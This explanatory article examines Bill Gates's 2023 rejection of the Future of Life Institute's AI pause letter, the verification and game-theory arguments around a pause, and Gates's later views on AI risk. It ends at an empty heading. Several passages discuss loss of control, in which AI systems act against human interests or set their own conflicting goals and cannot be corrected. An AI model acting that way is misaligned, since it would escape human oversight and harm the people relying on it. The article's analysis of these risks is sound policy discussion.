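# Bill Gates's rejection of the 2023 AI pause letter

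## The pause letter and what Gates told Reuters

On Monday 3 April 2023 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told the news agency Reuters that he did not think asking "one particular group" to pause its work on AI would solve the challenges ahead. Reuters ran the interview the next day. Gates was responding to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Rigby (2023), in *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won’t ‘solve challenges’*, called these his first public comments since the letter set off a debate, and quoted about sixty words from him. By December 2026 Gates was saying that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, though he did not expect one.

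### What the letter asked for

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In mid-March 2023 it released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own. The next week, according to BigDATAwire's *Bill Gates Says the Age of AI Has Begun* (2023), Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a cloud service for the same kind of AI.

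The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found, saw this as an "out-of-control race" between labs. As evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, FLI cited OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4 in its footnotes. OpenAI had also released a long account of GPT-4's risks along with the model. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, more bluntly called that account a reason to pause, arguing that no single company could find and fix all the harms or forecast the effect on society.

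The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted developers to help policymakers move much faster on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

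The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, that the governance work would take longer than six months. It described the pause as a way to channel political will towards that work.

The pause FLI proposed would have stopped only the training of the next *frontier models*, those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. By FLI's account, only "a very small pool of actors" could train them. FLI stated in its letter that it was not asking for a halt to AI research. Systems already on the market could stay in use, and labs could keep making them safer and more accurate.

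Some of the plan was vague. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the first day that the letter lacked a definition of "powerful" and a method of verification. FLI answered the first point with *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which most researchers accept as a rough measure of its power. A pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but FLI did not name the threshold or list the key actors.

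The letter's signatories asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". In this debate, loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and nobody can correct them. Writers on the subject associate it mainly with *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

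FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Kahn counted more than 1,100 names on the first day, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the AI company Stability AI, and Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. FLI's page now lists 31,810. A few early names were false because someone shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended and people maliciously signed it in other people's names.

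The embargo also explains a confusion over dates. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the public learned of it about a week later. Kahn's report is from 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives the same day for Bengio's signature. Fast Company Middle East's *Bill Gates becomes the latest tech leader* puts publication on the Tuesday, which was the 28th. Rigby's story uses both dates, saying that the letter came out "last week" but also that Gates's essay on AI, posted on 21 March, preceded it by a day. The one-day gap is correct by the date on the letter, but Gates published his essay a week before most people had heard of the letter, and the essay was not a reply to it.

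### Where Gates stood in March 2023

In *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates wrote that two demonstrations of technology in his life had struck him as revolutionary. The first, in 1980, was the graphical user interface, the windows and icons that later became the basis of Microsoft Windows. The second was an OpenAI model's performance on a biology exam. In mid-2022 he challenged the company to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology test, an American exam for school pupils working at college level, without specific training on its questions. He expected this to take two or three years. By September the model had answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and written six long answers, and an outside examiner gave it the top mark.

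Most of the essay is about what AI might do for poor people. Five million children under five die every year, nearly all of them born in poor countries, and Gates hoped that AI would make scarce health workers more productive, help patients who never see a doctor and speed up drug discovery. In American schools he focused on mathematics, and he expected software within five to ten years that could adapt to how each pupil learns. He did not think market forces would produce these benefits on their own. He wrote that they were more likely to do the opposite, so governments and philanthropists would have to steer the technology.

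In a few paragraphs on loss of control, Gates wrote that a machine could "possibly" decide that humans were a threat or stop caring about them, but that the problem was "no more urgent today than it was" before the advances of the previous few months. He took the prospect of superintelligence, which he called "strong" AI, seriously. He expected it to arrive in a decade or in a century and thought it would probably be able to set its own goals. He left open whether people should try to prevent it from ever being developed, and said the question would grow more pressing with time. He maintained that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought strong AI substantially closer.

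This was roughly his settled view that spring, though his wording varied. In February he had told the Forbes reporter Alex Konrad that losing control of AI was a long-term issue, "not yet upon us", and a valid subject for debate. When he was asked on a Financial Times podcast a few weeks later whether strong AI worried him, he replied, "It's fine, there's no threat" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says A.I. is ‘quite dangerous technology’*). That offhand answer is the outlier, and the essay is the better guide to what he thought.

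The pause letter's footnotes cite two of the three books that Gates credited with shaping his thinking, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* by FLI's Max Tegmark. So he knew the argument for alarm from its main sources, but he disagreed with the letter about whether GPT-4 had made it urgent.

Elon Musk made his best-known comment on Gates and AI on 27 March, a week before the Reuters interview. NDTV reproduces the tweet with its date. Musk was replying to a Twitter user who had quoted the essay and said it was "big" to see someone like Gates so bullish (Business Today, 2023). He wrote that he remembered early meetings with Gates: "His understanding of AI was limited. Still is." Musk was mocking the essay, since Gates had not yet rejected the pause.

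### His ties to Microsoft and OpenAI

Gates had a larger stake in the matter than Reuters's readers could tell from the article. Rigby mentioned Microsoft's multi-billion-dollar investments in OpenAI and described Gates as working full-time for his foundation. Gates had left Microsoft's board in March 2020, as Fortune (2020) reported, but he told Konrad that he still spent perhaps 10% of his time with Microsoft's product groups and had given OpenAI feedback over the summer of 2022.

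He also owned 103 million Microsoft shares, around 1% of the company, according to *Bill Gates got $2 billion richer after Microsoft mentioned A.I* (Pringle, 2023). At the price Pringle gives for late April 2023, those shares were worth about $30 billion, a quarter of his fortune. Microsoft shares also made up 27% of his foundation's endowment at their 2022 peak, according to GeekWire, and the trust that manages the money began selling them only in the last quarter of 2023. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, and it reportedly added $10 billion in January 2023.

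Gates had been in contact with OpenAI since 2016, when he still sat on Microsoft's board. Microsoft executives claim that he brokered the partnership between the two companies, according to Quartz's summary of a 2024 Business Insider investigation. Fortune (2025) writes of his "initial hesitancy", though both accounts could be true. Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024) covers a conversation in which Gates told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he had watched the company's work evolve and had been "very skeptical". His doubt was technical. He had told OpenAI's researchers that language models would reach a limit unless someone built explicit knowledge and symbolic logic into them, but the researchers changed his mind by showing him what larger models could do.

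A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have first affected a company whose success was making Gates richer. This doesn't show that he argued in bad faith, but readers would want to know it, and a profile of him as a retired technologist turned philanthropist leaves it out.

### The interview, line by line

The story took its headline from Gates's remark, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges." He did not identify the group. Taken literally, he was objecting to a *unilateral pause*, in which some developers or countries stop while others carry on. FLI had asked for a *joint pause*, which all the main developers would observe at once. Perhaps Gates assumed that only the labs already inclined to listen would comply, so a request for a joint pause would produce a unilateral one. That is a reasonable fear, but he did not explain it to Reuters.

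Rigby's opening paragraph is broader than the quotation below it. Rigby writes that "calls to pause the development of artificial intelligence" will not solve the challenges, leaving out the quotation's "one particular group" and the letter's limit to systems beyond GPT-4. The next day's headline in Pringle (2023), *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*, went further by putting in quotation marks a sentence that Reuters had not quoted.

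Gates then said that there were clearly "huge benefits to these things" and that the task was to "identify the tricky areas". He did not list any, but his essay suggests he may have meant factual errors, people who use AI to do harm, workers who need retraining, and medical tools that need careful testing. Each is a problem to manage while development continues. Rigby summed up his position similarly, paraphrasing him as saying it would be better to focus on how best to use the new developments.

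In the last substantial quotation, Gates raises three questions. He did not really understand "who they're saying could stop". The letter's phrase "all AI labs" partly answers this, but FLI named no companies and set no threshold, so he had some reason to ask. He also asked, "would every country in the world agree to stop"? FLI had written about governments stepping in, but did not say which ones or what should happen if some refused.

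The third question, "why to stop", may matter most. FLI had given its reasons at length, and Gates had rejected the central one in an essay published thirteen days before the interview, when he denied that the recent advances made loss of control more urgent. People who accept FLI's premise have reason to work out who would stop and which countries would agree, but there is little point in doing so for those who share the view in Gates's essay.

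Reuters did not quote Gates directly on enforcement. Rigby summarized him as saying that the details of any pause "would be complicated to enforce" and that it was hard to understand how a pause could work globally. Gates may well have said something close to both. Calling enforcement complicated is much weaker than calling it impossible, but later accounts made the claim stronger. Pringle wrote that Gates pointed to "large holes in enforcement" and to the need for agreement from companies across the world, though his quoted words were about countries. Fast Company Middle East described him in its headline as the latest technology leader to call a pause impractical. In the words Reuters quoted, Gates asked questions and did not claim to know that the answers were no.

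Gates ended by acknowledging "a lot of different opinions in this area". Even the letter's critics differed, and Kahn had collected several of their views on the first day. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the letter fed the hype around AI and drew attention away from harms already happening. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of modern machine learning, called a moratorium "a terrible idea", citing new uses of AI in education, health care and food. He also argued that there was no realistic way to carry one out unless governments enforced it, a firmer claim than anything Reuters quoted from Gates.

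## Gates's reasons, the replies and the evidence since

Three days before Gates spoke to Reuters, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed much of what he would ask in an FAQ. The FAQ does not mention him, and FLI's staff seem never to have answered him by name afterwards. But the FAQ, later interviews with the letter's backers and more than three years of research on verifying AI agreements provide enough material to examine each of his questions.

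### Who would stop

FLI answered by pointing to a small pool of developers and a threshold on training compute, but it gave no figure for the threshold, so Gates had a point. A rough calculation suggests that FLI could have supplied one without much trouble.

Suppose FLI had drawn the line at GPT-4 itself. OpenAI has not published the figure, but outside estimates come to about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A leading data-centre chip of that generation did perhaps 1.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about a third of its rated speed, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

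2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1.1 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 23,000 chips

A longer run or better use of the chips could change this estimate by a factor of two, but the list of candidates would stay short. In spring 2023 very few organisations had that many chips and the engineers to keep them working together for three months. In the same month as the letter, Shavit (2023) argued more generally in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training on this scale leaves such a large physical footprint that it is mostly done by big companies and governments. A threshold would also have settled Pringle's question of whether Tesla's robots and self-driving cars counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4, since Tesla would only have had to add up the operations used in training.

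That answer is weaker now, though. Nvidia's later H100 chip is about three times as fast, so the same run now needs fewer than 8,000 of them. Better training methods also produce the same ability with fewer operations. FLI was right about the "very small pool of actors" for a six-month pause in 2023, but over several years the pool would have grown, and somebody would have had to keep lowering the threshold to hold models at the same level of ability.

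### Would every country agree

Gates explained this worry better five weeks later in an interview with ABC's Rebecca Jarvis for Good Morning America, *Bill Gates talks concerns over artificial intelligence* (2023). "If you just pause the good guys and you don't pause everyone else," he said, "you're probably hurting yourself." Bove (2023) reports in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research* that Gates feared "bad guys" who got ahead could use AI to drive cyberattacks. ABC also asked whether he could guarantee that the good guys would build the strongest systems, and he replied that stopping them would guarantee the opposite. He repeated the argument about bad actors in an essay that July.

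Gates did not define "the good guys." Bove called the term subjective and described two rivalries it might fit, Microsoft against Google and the United States against China.

This is a sound argument against a unilateral pause, but FLI had asked for a joint one. The table below illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
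| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Gates was talking about the case where A pauses and B races. A gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by racing too, so A has hurt itself, as he said. FLI wanted both to pause and get 3 each, which is more than the 2 each gets if both race. But either side can then raise its 3 to a 4 by carrying on in secret.

So a country gains 1 by cheating. If the other side detects it with probability p and then imposes a penalty F, cheating is no longer worthwhile once p × F is greater than 1. The mildest penalty is that the pact collapses and both sides race, which takes the cheat from 4 down to 2. With that penalty of 2, inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheating to deter it, but with a penalty of 5 they only need to catch more than a fifth. Whether every country would agree therefore depends largely on whether they can check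 up on each other.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made both points when he explained why he had not signed. He told CNN that if people in America stopped, people in China would not, and that "It's very hard to verify whether people are doing it". *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) quotes him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic". Hinton rejected the pause on these grounds without sharing Gates's relaxed view of loss of control. He had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers, considered AI an existential risk, and thought it close enough that people should already be working very hard on it. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

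Heads of AI companies said similar things. Google's Sundar Pichai called the pause "sort of a collective action problem", and Aidan Gomez of the startup Cohere thought it "not plausibly implementable" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*).

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, answered the China objection in September 2023, without referring to Gates. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he called the US-China problem "overhyped" and a favourite of lobbyists who want to derail regulation. He said China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than America had because the Communist Party was terrified that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow the Party. He also thought that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it.

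Tegmark was in effect disputing the 4 in the table, the value of racing alone. If racing alone ends in disaster, it is worth less than 3, and the temptation to cheat disappears, though each side still fears that the other has not understood this. This is a real answer, but it only persuades governments that share his view of the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away, as Gates thought it might be, will still see an advantage in cheating.

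The economist Li Gan works out a much fuller version of this game in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In Gan's example, a rival six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because the rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances and has less to copy as it closes the gap. A rival with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

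In Gan's model, a joint pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. This condition gets harder to meet over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A country that cheats could then reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the pause is sustainable for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Even under good conditions, the two countries may fail to agree, because both racing is also a stable outcome.

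Gan assumed the payoffs and set the example in a future period of very rapid progress, so the figures are not forecasts. Still, FLI's proposed six-month pause is well under nineteen months.

### What inspectors could check

Shavit's scheme was one of the few detailed proposals available when the letter came out. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data and settings, and inspectors would check that rerunning the training produced the saved copies. They would need to check only a random sample of chips. If one chip in a hundred took part in a forbidden run, for example, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

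Shavit acknowledged that the design had unsolved problems. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all.

Later researchers have proposed many more methods and attached much the same warning. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and putting up cameras right away if governments let them in. The vast majority of the other approaches needed years of research first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks, any one of which could eventually verify an agreement by itself:

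- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

They say a determined state could probably get round the hardware layers until engineers improve them substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated several methods as needing research and development. One of them, which would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically, had no prototype.

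Scher and Thiergart expected training to be difficult to recognise from its power use if the operator was trying to hide it, but there has been some progress. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a meter outside the chips usually picked up the rhythm of concealed training within a day, and the best disguise wasted a lot of computing. That is well above the one-in-two chance of detection that the table requires with the mildest penalty. But the method only helps in a building that inspectors know about and have fitted with a meter.

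Finding the other buildings is harder. Tegmark told Albergotti that big clusters of AI chips use megawatts of power and that "You can detect it from space". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The 23,000 older chips in the estimate above would probably have been over that limit, while the 8,000 H100s that could do the same job now would be under it. However, the largest training runs have grown enormously since GPT-4.

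Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, which is more than enough to train a model like GPT-4 in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. They are more optimistic about declared sites and about tracking new chips, because so few factories can make the chips. They considered only technical feasibility, not politics.

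A cap on computing also leaves researchers free to find methods that do more with the same hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the difficult question of how to check limits on the research itself.

Hinton's "very hard to verify" was fair in 2023 and still is for hidden sites, but it now looks too pessimistic for declared ones. FLI turned first to a few well-known labs and asked for a pause of only six months, which inspectors and whistleblowers could probably have policed without new technology. A lasting agreement between Washington and Beijing needs a far more extensive verification system, which nobody has built yet.

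### Why stop

Gates weighed the "huge benefits" of AI against the case for a pause. The Future of Life Institute did not deny those benefits, and in its letter it looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the powerful systems they already had. Much of what Gates hoped for in health and education depended on people building products on models like GPT-4 and testing them carefully, which they could have done during the pause. The pause would have delayed only the next generation of models, by six months. That delay may do serious harm if those models would save many lives, but much less than giving up the benefits of AI would.

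FLI's precedent for stopping to write safety rules was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted some of these experiments as too hazardous, and at Asilomar they and government experts agreed on rules for doing the work safely. The comparison makes an AI pause look rather easier than it would be, because the biologists at Asilomar were mostly academics and did not have to worry about rivals launching products.

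FLI's FAQ also addressed the fear that others would use the pause to overtake, saying that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". That was probably true in 2023. Bove noted that the Chinese search company Baidu had disappointed investors with its chatbot that March and that censorship limited the data Chinese firms could train on. Epoch AI later found, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes, that Chinese models have been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. A six-month pause would cut that lead to one month if Chinese developers kept up their pace, but they would probably slow down with nobody to copy, as the follower does in Gan's model.

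That margin has since gone. By Sebastian Raschka's calculation, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) in December 2026 was Chinese and about three months behind the best closed models, measured by public release. In Gan's analysis, a leader that halted stayed ahead for twice as long as its raw lead. If that ratio held for a three-month lead, which is a crude assumption, the follower would catch up after about six months. Epoch AI and Raschka measured different gaps, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend. But an American pause without China would be much riskier now than FLI's answer suggested in 2023.

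FLI also weakened its own case by conceding that the governance work would outlast the pause. A pause short enough that rivals couldn't exploit it would therefore have ended before the rules were ready. FLI hoped the pause would build political will for the remaining work, but that is a weaker reason to stop than having the rules ready at the end.

### Interests and outcome

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is the obvious reason to distrust Gates here. Fast Company Middle East mentioned the company's investments directly after his remark about "one particular group" but did not accuse him of anything, and it is hard to find a named critic who did at the time. The suspicion is reasonable. By late 2025 Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion according to Fortune. But a financial interest doesn't determine whether he was right, and Hinton made the same argument about China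 after quitting Google. Some signatories had interests too. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, a smaller competitor of OpenAI, and a halt on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have given it a chance to catch up.

Direct replies to Gates are scarce, and Musk's jibe came too early to be one. Two of the letter's most prominent supporters, Musk and Tegmark, later agreed with Gates that a pause was unlikely. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," Musk told a conference in France in June 2023, but he had wanted to put his view on the record. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause either, but had wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down. Gates had treated the letter as a policy proposal and found it impractical, while Musk and Tegmark had seen it mainly as a way to start an argument.

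No leading lab announced a pause, and the six months ran out on 22 September 2023. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) took some credit for hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, pointed out that no new laws had passed and that no major technology company had committed to being open about its training data. FLI had suggested in its FAQ that the labs would like a pause themselves but felt pressure to keep going. None of them would pause first in 2023. Tegmark blamed the competition between them, which he called "a race to the bottom" in The Decoder, and Pichai had said something close to this in March. In 2026, AI company staff and several chief executives did call for a slower pace.

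## Gates on AI risk from May 2023 to January 2026

### Extinction as a global priority

At the end of May 2023, eight weeks after he asked Reuters "why to stop", Gates signed a warning that was in one respect starker than the pause letter. The *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, calls for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gates is eighth on the list of signatories, with his private office, Gates Ventures, as his affiliation. The pause letter had attracted some false names, but his signature here is very unlikely to be a prank, because the organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

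Signing the statement did not commit anyone to a pause. Geoffrey Hinton, who had refused to sign the pause letter, is first on the list of signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, though their companies were in the race that FLI wanted to interrupt. According to TechYes, the drafters kept the statement to 22 words to make it as widely acceptable as possible. They left out any date, probability, cause or remedy.

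Someone who puts the chance of extinction at only 1%, perhaps decades away, could sign the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk in good conscience, because 1% of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, several times the toll of COVID-19. Extinction "from AI" would also include a terrorist using an AI-designed virus, as well as machines taking over. To support the pause letter too, that person would need to believe that the danger might come with the next models, that six months would help, and that rivals would also stop. Gates had rejected the first claim in his March essay and doubted the last.

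The two positions are consistent, though Gates's emphasis had shifted since March. He had now endorsed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics, a subject he had campaigned on for years.

### Five risks and the comparison with cars

In July 2023, Gates published *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, his fullest treatment of AI risk that year. He discussed five common worries in turn.

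| Risk | How serious he thought it | What he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and misinformation | Could tip a close election | Public scepticism, AI that detects fakes, clear law on labelling |
| Attacks on people and governments | "A top concern" for the security industry | Better AI for defenders, a global body |
| Lost jobs | As big as the arrival of the PC, but less dramatic than the Industrial Revolution | Retraining and support from governments and businesses |
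| Bias and invented facts | Fixable over time | Better training of models, users who check the answers |
| Students who let AI write for them | Similar to the worry over pocket calculators | Teachers who use AI in their lessons |

In the passage on attacks, Gates argued against a pause, writing that nobody should try to "temporarily keep people from implementing new developments in AI", because cybercriminals would not stop making new tools, and neither would people who wanted to use AI to design nuclear weapons or bioterror attacks. This misdescribes FLI's proposal, which would have let security teams keep using GPT-4 and building on it. Few criminals train frontier models. They mostly use what companies sell or release, so a pause in training frontier models would also have delayed the criminals' next tools. His argument is stronger when applied to hostile governments, which can train their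 own models.

Gates also worried that governments, each wanting the most powerful technology to deter the others, would race to build cyberweapons and leave everyone worse off. He suggested that they consider a global body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. He credited the nonproliferation regime with preventing all-out nuclear war, but the two countries most able to fight such a war kept their arsenals, and deterrence probably did more to restrain them. An agency able to inspect AI labs would also have removed much of the difficulty he saw in policing a pause, but he did not make that connection.

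Gates based his optimism on history, writing that the best reason to think people could manage AI was that "we have done it before". After the first car crashes, he wrote, people adopted speed limits, safety standards, licences and drink-driving laws rather than banning cars.

For most of the five risks this is reasonable. A school that handles AI-written essays badly can change its rules next term, and voters who fall for one fake video will be warier of the next. Car safety improved in the same way, through many crashes that society as a whole survived, but it improved slowly. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the Model T went on sale. Gates weakened this part of the comparison a year later, when he said on a podcast that other technologies had developed more slowly than AI and had clearer upper limits. By August 2026 he was calling the AI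 era "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different", according to TechSpot.

The inference from past successes is weak for a catastrophe, even if AI is no different from earlier technologies. Suppose people have managed all ten dangerous technologies they have faced. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for judging the next case from a run of successes, the chance of failing with the eleventh is 1 ÷ (10 + 2), or about 8%. People could accept that risk if failure meant a wave of email scams, but not if it meant extinction. The record is also bound to look good, because nobody would be here to count a technology that had killed everyone.

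Gates didn't claim that history covered AI that could learn any subject or task. He set such AI aside, whether it was a decade or a century away, and left three questions open: what if a "super AI" set its own goals, what if they conflicted with humanity's, and should people make one at all? He argued that long-term risks should not crowd out immediate ones, which is a reason to focus on the immediate risks but not evidence that the long-term ones are small. The "manageable" in his title therefore applies only to the five risks he discussed. Fortune (2023) missed this and reported that he was dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity. *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (Henshall, 2023) highlighted a more representative line, that the future was neither as grim nor as rosy as others thought.

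### "If we knew how to slow it down"

Gates returned to the idea of a global body in a podcast with Altman released on 11 January 2024. Altman suggested that an agency like the IAEA could oversee extraordinarily powerful future systems, and said he had found almost universal support for this among the heads of state he had met. Gates had proposed much the same thing six months earlier, but now he sounded gloomier. He replied that to stop the whole world from doing something dangerous, "you'd almost want global government", and that countries already found it hard to cooperate on climate and terrorism. In context, he was explaining why the job was so hard, though the Fox Business headline, *Bill Gates floats 'global government' during discussion of AI regulation*, makes his remark look like a proposal.

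Eleven days later he was blunter in Leading's *56. Bill Gates* (2024), an episode of Alastair Campbell and Rory Stewart's interview podcast. PC Gamer's *The key thing is that the good guys have better AIs* quotes him as dismissing the idea that the issue was "AIs getting out of control". He worried instead about people with ill intent having the more powerful AI. He said nobody was going to stop development globally, though somebody could argue for a world army to "go around and invade computer labs". That is a caricature of enforcement, since the schemes researchers have worked out rely mostly on records, meters and inspectors. The remark suggests that in early 2024 he was not taking an international halt seriously as a policy. However, he hadn't ruled out a bad ending. In February, he said he would want to know how humanity had "dealt with that challenge", as Royle (2024) reported in *If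 Bill Gates could ask a time traveler anything*.

In Next Big Idea Club's *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think*, the transcript of the podcast in which he compared AI with earlier technologies, an interviewer asked Gates that year whether AI was moving too fast. "If we knew how to slow it down," he replied, a lot of people would probably consider it. He saw no plausible mechanism for slowing it, given the incentives on individuals, companies and governments, though he thought that understanding the incentives on governments might be enough by itself. He also said that nobody could expect companies to give up a market opportunity unless governments set the rules.

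Gates was uneasy about open-source releases, which put a model beyond its maker's control. Defenders of the practice told him they would stop if the models got too good. He asked whether they would recognize that point, and whether they would really stop there or wait until the next model. He agreed that the most sophisticated models perhaps should not be open, but he found that people who accepted this in principle became vague when he asked where to draw the line. FLI had faced the same problem with its own threshold.

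The host, Rufus Griscom, suggested that if AI development stopped that day, companies would still need ten years to learn to use what already existed. This is one of the better arguments for a pause, because it means people would lose little in the meantime. Gates disagreed, saying that adoption would take much less than ten years because users could ask for what they wanted in plain English instead of learning menus and formulas. If he was right, people would start to miss out on new benefits fairly soon during a long pause, though this hardly matters for a pause of six months.

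By September Gates was more optimistic. When a reporter asked about predictions of doom in The Verge's *Bill Gates has a good feeling about AI* (2024), he talked about tutoring and a decade of rising productivity, which he called "overwhelmingly very good news". He said there would be "issues" as AI grew more powerful and bad actors used it. He also played down misinformation, the first risk in his 2023 essay. He said people could already type crazy things into a word processor and, apart from deepfakes, he was not sure that AI changed the balance.

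### The button that doesn't exist

In December 2024 Gates recommended *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and by then ran Microsoft's AI division. It was the book on AI he recommended most, including to heads of state, according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'*.

BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The ‘Three Main Risks’* reproduces the list of worries from Gates's review. The first risk was rapid economic disruption, including to white-collar jobs. The second was the control problem, or the difficulty of keeping advanced AI in line with human values and interests. The third was that AI would make bad actors more capable of cyberattacks, biological weapons and threats to national security. Gates had left loss of control out of the 2023 essay and dismissed it in January, but it was now one of the three risks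 he said he often raised. But he thought the third risk created "the biggest challenge of our time", containment, which means limiting the dangers of these technologies while keeping their benefits. Suleyman's remedies ranged from an emergency off switch to new global treaties. Gates called the agenda appropriately ambitious but thought readers might wonder whether people could do it all in time.

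He also wrote that competition for profit and power made technological progress "essentially unstoppable". This seems to contradict the idea that treaties could contain it, and some readers complained of the same contradiction in Suleyman's book.

Readers on the forum Hacker News quoted the passage from the review that is closest to the pause debate. In it, Gates agreed "in theory" with the historian Yuval Noah Harari that people should learn to trust each other before they develop advanced AI. If he had a magic button to "slow this whole thing down for 30 or 40 years", to give people time to build trust and agree on what they wanted, he wrote, "I might press it." But he said there was no such button, and the technologies would arrive "regardless of what any individual or company does".

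Gates's position had moved a long way from "why to stop". FLI had asked for six months, and he was now tempted by a delay of at least 30 years. He hedged heavily, and a magic button has none of the drawbacks of a real policy, but someone who saw no reason to slow down would not be tempted to press it. By the end of 2024 his main objection was that a slowdown was impossible, and he had partly conceded that it might be desirable. He said it was impossible for individuals and companies but did not mention governments acting together, which FLI had wanted if the labs failed to act.

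One Hacker News reader asked whether an AI pause was really harder to coordinate than action on climate change, which Gates does think worth attempting. Another answered that carbon emissions are a by-product of the energy people want, whereas the advanced AI people want is itself the threat. That is a real difference, because a country can replace a coal plant with a nuclear one and still have electricity, but nobody has a safe substitute to offer a government that wants the most capable AI. The first reader also noted that frontier models are expensive to train, so far fewer parties would have to agree than on carbon.

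### Work and biological weapons

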